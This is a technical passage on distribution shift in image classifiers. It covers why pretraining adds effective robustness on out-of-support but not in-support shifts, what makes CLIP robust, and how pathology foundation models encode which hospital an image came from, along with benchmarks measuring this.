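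Even if the linear trend is perfect, a model above the line is not necessarily better. Miller and colleagues point out that anyone can produce such a model by replacing some of a good model's answers with random guesses. Take a two-class model with 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy, which lies exactly on the line with slope 0.7. If it guesses on half of the images, its accuracy falls to 72.5% ID and about 68.8% OOD. The line predicts only 66.2% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the worse model has an effective robustness of about 2.6 points. Miller and colleagues recommend that papers report both ID and OOD accuracy and include a scatter plot of comparable models, so that readers can see whether a claimed gain in robustness is also an improvement in accuracy.

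## Controlled experiments on what pretraining can and cannot fix

Pretraining gave models clear effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch and iWildCam but almost none on ImageNetV2. To explain this difference, Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike the task's training data but doesn't correct biases the model picks up from that data. They support this with a theorem about a simple classifier and experiments on images. Other researchers have altered the pretraining data to find out which parts of it produce robustness.

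### Why the starting weights matter only for unfamiliar inputs

The theorem concerns logistic regression. The classifier has one weight for each feature of an input x, and the sign of the weighted sum w·x gives the predicted class, which is −1 or 1. Training minimizes the loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x)),

where the sum runs over the task's training examples and y is the correct class. Gradient descent starts from initial weights w_init and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In this setting, pretraining can only change w_init.

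The theorem needs two conditions. The loss must have a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The training inputs must also lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the full space, which means that at least one feature, or combination of features, is zero in every training example. With a suitable step size, gradient descent then ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W),

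where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

In the proof, each gradient step changes the weights by a weighted sum of training inputs, all of which lie in W, so the part of w_init orthogonal to W never changes. That part doesn't affect the loss, because its dot product with every training input is zero. Within W, the loss has a single minimum, so training reaches the same w* from every starting point.

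In an invented example, a classifier labels photographs as cat (1) or dog (−1) using two features. The first is 1 for a cat-like shape and −1 for a dog-like shape, and it matches the label 75% of the time. The second is 0 by day and 1 at night, and all the training photographs were taken by day. Training sets the shape weight to ln 3, or about 1.10, and leaves the night weight at its initial value.

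| Starting point | Initial weights | Final weights | Score for a cat shape by day | Score for a cat shape at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.5, −2.0) | (1.10, −2.0) | 1.10 | −0.90 |
| Pretrained | (0.2, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The two classifiers give the same label to every daytime photograph. At night, the randomly initialized one labels cat shapes as dogs, while the pretrained one still classifies by shape. Pretraining helped here because it had set the night weight to zero, but pretraining on a different dataset might have set it to −2.

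Now suppose that the second feature is the setting, 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors, and that it matches the label in 90% of the training photographs, independently of shape. The training inputs then span the plane, so no direction is orthogonal to all of them, and training reaches weights of about (1.10, 2.20) from any starting point, pretrained or not. With these weights, the classifier follows the setting whenever setting and shape disagree. Its accuracy is 90% on familiar data but falls to 50% on new data where setting and species are unrelated, even though shape alone would give 75%.

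A neural network's loss can have many minima, and fine-tuning often stops after a few passes through the data. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a pattern in real networks but does not prove that it exists.

### Synthetic shifts with and without new kinds of input

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two types of shift. In an in-support shift, such as the change of setting above, any input in the new data could reasonably have appeared in the task's training data, though perhaps at a different frequency. In an out-of-support shift, such as the change from day to night, some inputs could not have appeared in the training data.

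To test whether the distinction matters for neural networks, they altered ImageNet in four ways.

| Shift | Type | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | In-support | Half the images have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All images have a random tint |
| Label shift | In-support | 500 of the classes make up 20% of the images | The same classes make up 80% |
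| Unseen tint | Out-of-support | No tint | Random tint |
| Flip | Out-of-support | Upright images | Upside-down images |

For each shift, they trained a vision transformer from scratch and fitted the baseline to versions of the model saved during training. They then fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained model, AugReg. The pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on both in-support shifts but substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts. Training a linear probe before full fine-tuning did not help on the in-support shifts.

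The boundary between the two types of shift is gradual. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied how often the tint matched the class, effective robustness stayed near zero at most settings but was higher at 90%. At 90%, few training images had a random tint, so the new data was almost out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models learned more from those few counterexamples, as Tu and colleagues found for language models.

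The amount of fine-tuning also matters. With a low learning rate or few passes through the data, a CLIP model that started as a zero-shot classifier kept some effective robustness even on the spurious tint shift, because fine-tuning had barely changed the original model, which had never learned the tint. But these settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the familiar and the shifted images, so a developer would have little reason to choose them.

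### Dividing real datasets

Real shifts usually mix both types. Some sketches look almost like photographs, for example, and most do not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore divided three ImageNet variants into in-support and out-of-support parts. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from images in the variant and used its output to estimate the ratio

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x),

which measures how likely an image x is under ImageNet's distribution compared with the variant's. Images with a ratio of at least 0.2 went into the in-support part. The team then measured 55 pretrained models against a line fitted to models trained only on ImageNet.

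| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very little on either part |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |

Out-of-support images may be harder, which would leave more room for improvement. To control for this, the team measured each image's difficulty by how many of 77 baseline models got it wrong, and reweighted the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones. The pretrained models' advantage shrank but remained large on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R.

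These two datasets fit the proposed rule, but the in-support evidence comes from only 0.3% of the images in ImageNet Sketch and 2% of those in ImageNet-R.

The ImageNetV2 result is harder to interpret. No model exceeded 1.80 points on the full dataset, even after pretraining on two billion image–text pairs. Yet the splitting method placed 81% of the images outside ImageNet's support, though they look like the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy may drop on ImageNetV2 because its examples are harder, rather than because models extrapolate poorly. If so, the examples are harder for models but not for people.

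Even if this is correct, the result limits how useful the split is in practice. A classifier may recognize an image's source by a detail that doesn't affect the task, so a hospital can't conclude that pretraining will help just because its slides are easy to distinguish from a model's training slides.

### Correcting bias as well as pretraining

If pretraining and bias correction address different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, where a model must handle later years and do well in the worst region. They trained 100 ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 25% to 100% of the training data as a baseline, and fine-tuned CLIP's version of ResNet-50 to test pretraining.

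To correct bias, the researchers used deep feature reweighting, a method introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues. It retrains only the final layer of a trained network, on data weighted so that every group (here, every world region) counts equally. This takes little compute because it keeps the network's existing features, on the assumption that they are already useful and the network merely combines them badly.

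Pretraining and reweighting each added some effective robustness, and the combination added the most. The team also identified the test images each method corrected, meaning those the baseline usually got wrong and the improved model usually got right across 64 training runs. The images corrected by pretraining overlapped little with those corrected by reweighting, and the combined model corrected most of both sets.

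The small overlap is good evidence that the methods do different things, but it doesn't prove that one fixes extrapolation and the other fixes bias. The reweighting step used labelled images from FMoW's out-of-distribution validation set, so it may also have helped the model adapt to later years. Reweighting only the original training data would better separate the effect of correcting bias from that of adapting to later years.

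The result also differs from that of Miller and colleagues, who found no clear effective robustness on FMoW from ImageNet pretraining or from a linear probe on CLIP. The most likely reason is that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned CLIP, which Miller and colleagues did not do in either test. Even so, pretraining's benefit on FMoW seems to depend on the model and the method, whereas its benefit on ImageNet Sketch is large enough to show up in many models.

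#### Sixty-four photographs for hair colour

In another test, models predicted whether people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, were blond. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can rely on gender and do badly on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

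Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a training set of only 64 images from 32 photographs of women and an edited copy of each. They used an image-editing model to change the woman's hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. They edited only the hair, so age, hairstyle and background could not predict hair color. CLIP fine-tuned on this set had high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on similar data were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more images.

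The result fits the proposed division of labour, with the edited photographs removing the bias and pretraining helping the model extrapolate from women to men. But the method needed more data than the 64 images, because the team chose the training settings by trying many such sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Hair colour is also common in web photographs and captions, and CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier with the class names "blond" and "non-blond". A set of 64 slides might help much less with tumour detection, where some zero-shot CLIP models are no better than chance.

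### Where the rule may not apply

The experiments mostly used full fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a zero-shot model can avoid a dataset's biases because it never trains on that dataset, and that averaging its weights with those of a fine-tuned model can preserve some of this benefit. The theorem applies only when training runs until the weights reach the minimum, so it doesn't cover zero-shot models or weight averaging.

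The team also studied only shifts where accuracy on familiar data strongly predicts accuracy on new data. This excludes Camelyon17, where effective robustness is not a meaningful measure. The account might still be correct for Camelyon17, but testing it would require directly comparing the accuracies of many training runs.

Pretraining can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Salman and colleagues, who found that a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was much less sensitive, so it would probably do better on new photographs that include tennis balls.

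For most real shifts, it is hard to tell in advance how much of the drop comes from each type of failure. A new camera trap's background is out-of-support because it never appeared in training. The model may also have learned to associate certain kinds of background with certain species, and this bias can cause errors at a new camera with a similar background. The rule suggests that pretraining will help with part of the drop, but it doesn't give the size of that part.

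### Which part of web data makes CLIP robust

Fang and colleagues tried to isolate what made CLIP robust on ImageNet variants. CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet models in the size and content of its training data, its loss function, and its use of captions in training and text prompts at test time.

One experiment tested whether captions add robustness, using the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. One set of models learned to match images with this text, and another learned to predict the usual class labels for the same images. Both sets showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on most of its variants, so the captions did not add robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

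They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without a language model, using YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
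| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. Changing the prompts or using similar loss functions on ImageNet data did not explain CLIP's advantage either. The earlier experiments with smaller training sets were evidence against dataset size as the explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause, and that captions helped indirectly by making it easy to collect varied images.

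This does not show which property of the distribution matters. A model might learn more general features from varied photographs, or the web data might simply include many sketches and paintings like those in the test sets.

#### Removing similar images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility. They combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

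For ImageNet Sketch, filtering out close matches to the test images removed 8.3 million training images, about 4% of the total. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14%, so most of CLIP's advantage remained. The team concluded that close matches could not be the main explanation for that advantage.

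But removing the closest matches to one set of sketches leaves many other sketches in the data. A sketch of a cat could still help a model recognize a sketch of a dog. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that after a similar removal of the closest matches to all the test sets combined, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics.

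For the new experiment, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images, which are mostly photographs, from renditions. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP models from scratch on equal-sized datasets that mixed the two kinds in different proportions, then tested the models on standard test sets after removing images of the wrong kind.

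| 57 million pretraining images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the pretraining data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, to 17.8%, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The classifier used to select natural images was imperfect, so a few renditions may have remained in the data and raised the 17.8% figure. The relative drop on renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect it to persist at larger scales, although they did not test any.

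The results contradict the team's 2023 conclusion, at least for renditions. Much of what looked like extrapolation from photographs to drawings came from training on drawings. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' terms, drawings were outside the support of the fine-tuning data but well within that of the pretraining data.

Models pretrained on more natural images did, however, need far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness on other photographs, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, as models trained on the full mixture. Varied web photographs therefore seem to help with new photographs, but they don't replace examples of a very different kind of image.

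### How little pretraining iWildCam needs

The experiments on CLIP all used variants of ImageNet. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked similar questions about iWildCam, where models pretrained on ImageNet follow a higher line than models trained from scratch. They pretrained standard networks on many datasets, fine-tuned each network on iWildCam and compared the resulting lines.

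| What they varied in pretraining | Effect on effective robustness at new cameras |
|---|---|
| Number of images | 5,000 gave about the same robustness as no pretraining, 25,000 a clear gain, and more images a larger gain |
| Number of classes in the labels | Merging 1,000 classes into 232 reduced it slightly, and merging them into 5 still left a clear gain |
| Subject | About 600,000 images of objects did as well as 600,000 images of animals |
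| Classes or images per class | With 60,000 images in total, more classes and more images per class worked equally well |
| Variety within each class | Using a third as many subclasses made no difference |
| Source | At 150,000 images, ImageNet, the wildlife collection iNaturalist and AI-generated pictures were similar, and abstract fractals were much worse |

Surprisingly for a wildlife task, pretraining on photographs of objects improved robustness as much as pretraining on photographs of animals, although the animal photographs gave slightly higher scores overall. Pretraining on fractals also gave more robustness than no pretraining. Fractals have no camera angle, so Miller and colleagues' conjecture that ImageNet helps by showing objects from many viewpoints can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining may also teach simpler features, such as edges and textures, that are less tied to the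 backgrounds at particular cameras.

Ramanujan and colleagues tested CLIP models pretrained on 15 million and 400 million images on iWildCam. All of them followed the same line relating in-distribution (ID) scores to scores at new cameras as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. CLIP's higher scores at new cameras were therefore what its higher ID scores predicted. More pretraining images added effective robustness at first, but the gain seems to have levelled off by the time the pretraining set reached the size of ImageNet.

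The finding that quantity matters on iWildCam need not conflict with the work of Fang and colleagues, who ruled out size as the cause of CLIP's robustness. The evidence against size came mostly from shrinking a task's own training set, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues changed the amount of pretraining before a separate fine-tuning stage.

The iWildCam scores are also noisy, so the comparisons could miss a small difference between two pretraining datasets. The results do not apply to every shift, either. Pretraining produces no separate line on FMoW, and in Ramanujan and colleagues' tests on DomainNet it produced one for only some pairs of image styles. They consider it an open question why iWildCam behaves differently.

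### Rare subjects in web data

Pretraining on web data may help little in specialised fields because images from those fields are rare online. To measure how much rarity matters, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects but also scenes and activities. They then counted how many examples in five pretraining datasets, of 3 million to 400 million examples each, contained each concept in both the image and the caption.

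Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

performance ≈ a + b log₁₀(frequency).

Each tenfold increase in the number of examples of a concept therefore comes with about the same gain. If b were 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples would add 10 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 would add another 10. Doubling the number would add about 3 points.

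The pattern remained for models trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets, and for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. But how often a concept appeared was not assigned at random. Rare concepts may be harder for other reasons, for example because they include many similar species of bird or snake. The formula therefore describes how performance varies between concepts, and adding examples of one concept could help more or less than it predicts.

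More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. Concept frequencies were also correlated across datasets (0.63 to 0.97), so a new web crawl would probably lack many of the same things. On a new test set of 290 rare concepts, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

These tests measure zero-shot recognition, which requires a model to have learned both a concept's name and its appearance. Fine-tuning supplies the labels, so a concept's rarity may matter less afterward. This is one reason CLIP could fail as a zero-shot classifier on WILDS and still provide useful features.

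More recent theoretical work suggests that adding rare cases also has a drawback. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) study models that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. They find that pretraining on a distribution with more extreme and unusual tasks helps a model identify the right task after a shift, but makes it generalize worse when pretraining data is limited. Their experiments used numerical sequences, so it is unclear whether this trade-off affects image models after fine-tuning.

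### Two explanations and what they predict

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles et al., 2021) might seem to conflict with these experiments. It defined several types of shift and, according to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, found that pretraining often improved performance under them, while most other methods helped mainly in specific settings.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. Pretraining can raise accuracy on an in-support shift without adding effective robustness, so it can be worth using even though it won't fix the bias.

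There are two main explanations for why pretraining helps little with a shift, and they lead to different predictions. The pretraining data may have too few images like those in the new domain, or the model may learn a bias from the fine-tuning data that pretraining does not remove.

| Change | If coverage is the problem | If bias is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add more general web data | Slow gains, because relevant images remain rare | Little or no gain in effective robustness |
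| Pretrain on images from the specialised field | Larger gains for the same number of images | Little gain while the fine-tuning data stays biased |
| Rebalance or edit the fine-tuning data | Little gain | Large gains, possibly from a small dataset |

Earlier results on WILDS provide some evidence for each. On iWildCam, photographs from additional cameras helped only when they came with their true labels, which suggests that the problem was not simply a shortage of camera-trap images. The labeled photographs may have helped by weakening the link between species and background, but they also gave the model more examples of rare species.

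On Camelyon17, by contrast, pretraining on unlabelled slides that included some from the test hospital nearly closed the gap, as the coverage explanation predicts. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also helped, but this result fits both explanations. The colour changes weaken any link between staining colour and tumours, and they also expose the model to colours absent from the training hospitals' slides.

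## Medical images from new hospitals

The coverage explanation suggests pretraining on images from the target field, and developers of pathology AI have already done this, using tissue images from many laboratories instead of general photographs. Their models are therefore a test of scale within a specialised field, not of web data. These foundation models, which are large pretrained models meant to be adapted to many tasks, recognise tumours very well. But their features also encode which hospital an image came from, and a classifier relying on these features can wrongly treat the hospital as evidence of disease.

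### How a hospital marks its images

Before a model receives a tissue image, technicians process the sample, cut it into thin sections, stain it and scan it. The usual stain combines haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue or purple, with eosin, which colours most other tissue pink. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) identifies tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to disease. A laboratory tends to keep the same routines, so its slides share a recognisable colour and contrast.

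The scanner can affect how a model represents an image more than the laboratory does. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) examined how the foundation model Phikon-v2 groups lymph-node images from the five Dutch hospitals in Camelyon17. Images from the three hospitals that used the same type of scanner formed a single cluster. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and the images from each formed a separate cluster.

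A new scanner can also change a model's predictions on the same tissue, though some models are less affected than others. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* compared predictions for one set of colorectal slides scanned on two machines. The correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.82 for a method that relied on ImageNet pretraining and 0.98 for MSIntuit, a tool that screens for a genetic defect in tumours.

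Hospital-specific traits such as the stain do the most harm when they become spurious features, as can happen when hospital A sends mostly tumours and hospital B mostly healthy tissue. A classifier that relies on the stain will then predict too many tumours at a third hospital whose stain resembles A's. Pretraining did not correct this kind of bias in the experiments with tinted photographs.

Pretraining can even make the shortcut easier to learn. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that self-supervised pretraining rewards a model for capturing any recurring structure in its data. That structure can include a laboratory's stain, which recurs on every slide the laboratory makes.

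### The robustness index

Two patches of tissue are neighbours if a pretrained model gives them similar features. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used these neighbours to test whether a model organises images by biology or by hospital. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and calculated

robustness index = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same hospital,

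with both counts summed over all patches. An index below 1 means that neighbours share a hospital more often than a class.

For a small invented example, take three patches and the four nearest neighbours of each, which makes 12 neighbours in total.

| | Same hospital | Different hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 7 | 1 |
| Different class | 3 | 1 |

Eight neighbours share the patch's class and ten share its hospital, so the index is 8 / 10 = 0.8.

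De Jong and colleagues applied the index to ten public foundation models. Their test set had 2,000 image patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data. The patches covered five cancer types, each in a different organ, and came from five medical centres. The table shows six of the models, with training-data sizes taken from *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). The last two columns give a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the cancer type and the hospital from each model's features. For the two Virchow models, these accuracies are for the shorter of two versions of their features.

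| Model | Pretraining data | Robustness index | Cancer-type accuracy | Hospital accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | 1.20 | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| Virchow | 1.5 million slides | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 slides | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| UNI | 100,000 slides | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Phikon | 40 million patches | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 460 million patches | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |

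Only Virchow2 scored above 1. A model with meaningless features would score about 1, because two randomly chosen patches in this test set have about a 21% chance of sharing a class and the same chance of sharing a hospital. Phikon-v2 scored lower than its predecessor, although it was pretrained on more than ten times as many patches.

The two Phikon models predicted both the cancer type and the hospital most accurately. De Jong and colleagues therefore question whether some of the accuracy on cancer types depends on recognising the hospital. Some hospitals supplied only three of the five cancer types, so knowing the hospital narrows the choice. A model would lose that advantage at a new hospital, but the experiment can't show how much less accurate it would be, because the training and test patches came from the same five hospitals.

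### Same-center confounders

De Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier to find out whether hospital marks cause errors. This classifier labels each patch using the nearest training patches, so one can identify exactly which of them caused a mistake. If a breast patch is labelled "colon", the colon patches among its neighbours are responsible. The researchers call these colon patches same-center confounders when they come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch.

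The analysis used only breast and colon cancer, because all five centres had supplied both. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% of the patches responsible for a misclassification would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was above 20% for every model, and for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest responsible patches came from the same centre.

A nearest-neighbour classifier uses all the features equally, whereas a trained linear classifier could in principle ignore those that record the hospital. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, apparently did not ignore them completely, since it made more errors on the patches that the nearest-neighbour method often got wrong because of the hospital. This evidence is weaker than the analysis of neighbours, as some patches may be hard for both methods.

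#### New slides from a familiar hospital

Accuracy can also fall sharply on new slides from the same hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on nine prostate slides from nine patients at one hospital, Radboud. The task was to tell benign tissue from different Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. They either trained and tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on different patches of one slide, or trained it on eight slides and tested it on the ninth.

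With Phikon's features, accuracy was 74.6% within a slide and 47.7% on a new slide. HistoEncoder, which was pretrained only on prostate tissue, scored 79.6% and 59.7%. Accuracy therefore fell by 27 and 20 points even though the hospital stayed the same. A study that compares familiar slides with slides from a new hospital could mistake the effect of a new patient or slide for the effect of the hospital. Nine slides are too few to estimate how large this effect usually is. Studies can avoid the problem by using different patients for training and for the in-distribution test.

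The same experiment shows that features that encode an image's source do not always lead to poor accuracy on new data, because they can also contain better information about the disease. HistoEncoder had the highest accuracy on new slides, and its features also identified the slide most accurately, at 90.3%. Virchow2 had the smallest share of neighbours from the same slide, but its accuracy on new slides was among the lowest, at 47.2%.

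### PathoROB and errors in diagnosis

De Jong later joined a larger team that developed PathoROB, a public benchmark for the robustness of pathology models. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues tested 20 foundation models on 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 models had robustness deficits, but the size of the deficits varied widely. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that co-led the work, classifiers could identify the hospital an image came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using a model's features.

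PathoROB also reported a case in which a classifier had learned to associate a particular hospital with healthy tissue. The classifier then confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

The benchmark has its own robustness index, which differs from the 2025 one. As Grisi and colleagues define it, the newer index ignores neighbours that share both class and hospital or neither. It also excludes neighbours from the same slide. The formula is

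index = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS is the number with another class from the same hospital. In the invented example, SO is 1 and OS is 3, so the newer index is 0.25 (assuming that none of the neighbours come from the patch's own slide), whereas the older one was 0.8. The newer index always lies between 0 and 1, and a model with an index of 0.5 gives biology and hospital equal weight.

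Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Virchow2 scored 1.2 on the old scale, and Filiot and colleagues report an average of 0.86 on the new one, but this difference does not mean that the model became less robust.

#### More data and more varied data

Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models in the PathoROB preprint had robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, and that these scores had a correlation of 0.692 with the size of the training data. Training on more pathology data thus seems to help, but the correlation does not isolate the effect of size, since developers of larger datasets may also use larger networks, better training methods and slides from more laboratories. BIFOLD says that the best results came from larger models with more diverse data and from models that combine images with text reports.

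*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* also suggests that the diversity of pretraining data matters more than its volume. It measured performance on clinical tasks rather than robustness, and found that CONCH, which was trained on images and text, did best overall. Phikon-v2's low score under the 2025 index is further evidence that adding patches is not enough.

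#### Correction after pretraining

Developers can try to remove hospital-specific signals without retraining the foundation model. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each image towards a common reference, while batch correction removes systematic differences between hospitals from the model's features. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte reported that performance still dropped between medical centres when both methods were used together.

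Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, got worse results from ComBat, a widely used batch correction method. They tested six foundation models on four tasks, each with whole slides from two hospitals. They varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training sets from none to the strongest possible, and used test sets with no such link. Any loss of accuracy as the training link grew stronger therefore came from using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

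Accuracy fell consistently as the link strengthened, although CONCH and KEEP, the two models trained on images and text, held up well on breast cancer subtypes. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which weights both diagnoses equally, averaged over the full range of link strengths. ComBat lowered this average in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset, and by 0.63 points overall. Its effect ranged from a gain of 7.8 points for CONCH on one lymph-node test to a loss of 8.5 points for KEEP on breast cancer subtypes.

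De Jong and colleagues had predicted this difficulty. Patients differ between hospitals, so features that distinguish hospitals may also contain information about disease, and removing those features can damage that information. The two studies also used different tests, and Carretero and colleagues had only two hospitals per task, so their results do not show that correction is generally useless. A hospital would need to check how correction affects diagnoses before using it.

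### A comparison with natural-image pretraining

A weakness of the PathoROB index on the Camelyon data is that two models' scores could be based on different sets of patches. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the model, had any neighbour that counted towards the index. Each neighbour of the other patches shared either both class and hospital with the patch, or neither.

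Their alternative, CRoMa (Cross-confounder Robustness Margin), gives every patch a score. It searches outward until it finds the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals, at an average distance d_SO, and the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital, at an average distance d_OS. The margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If d_OS is 0.30 and d_SO is 0.20, the margin is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. A positive margin means the patch is closer to the same tissue from other hospitals than to different tissue from its own.

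Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models and DINOv2-B, a model trained on natural images. The tumour and hospital columns below show how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier recognised each, with all classes weighted equally.

| Model | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
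| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (natural images) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

DINOv2-B recognised both tumours and hospitals less accurately than any of the pathology models. Pathology pretraining seems to have strengthened both signals, and in many models it strengthened the hospital signal more. Of the 20 pathology models, 11 had a lower median margin than DINOv2-B and 12 had a lower PathoROB index.

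The natural-image model has a slightly higher margin than UNI2-h, for example, but makes far more errors in recognising tumours, so its margin does not make it a better choice for diagnosis. The comparison shows that pretraining on the right kind of image can raise accuracy without making a model less sensitive to hospitals. The best pathology models were both more accurate and less sensitive to hospitals, though even Virchow2 had a non-positive margin on about one patch in eight.

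#### Whether the margin predicts losses at new hospitals

The margin describes a model's features rather than its diagnoses, so Grisi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between hospital and class, and compared each model's loss in performance with its margin. At hospitals that were in the training data, models with higher margins lost less performance. The rank correlations on the three datasets were 0.88, 0.93 and 0.93, where 1 would mean that the margin ranked the models perfectly.

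When the test was repeated with data from unseen hospitals or cohorts, the correlations fell to 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77. This is expected, because a new hospital can cause errors unrelated to the shortcut in the training data. The margin can help a developer choose between foundation models before training a classifier, but it can't replace a test at the new hospital.

### Fine-tuning for robustness

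Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. This improved every model and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. On the Camelyon part of the benchmark, Midnight-12k rose from 0.478 to 0.907 and Phikon-v2 from 0.019 to 0.702, but the original Phikon reached only 0.244.

None of the five Camelyon hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning data, so the models had not just learned to ignore those hospitals. The clusters in Phikon-v2's features matched the hospitals before fine-tuning and had no relation to whether the tissue contained tumour. After fine-tuning, the clusters matched tumour status and had almost no relation to the hospital.

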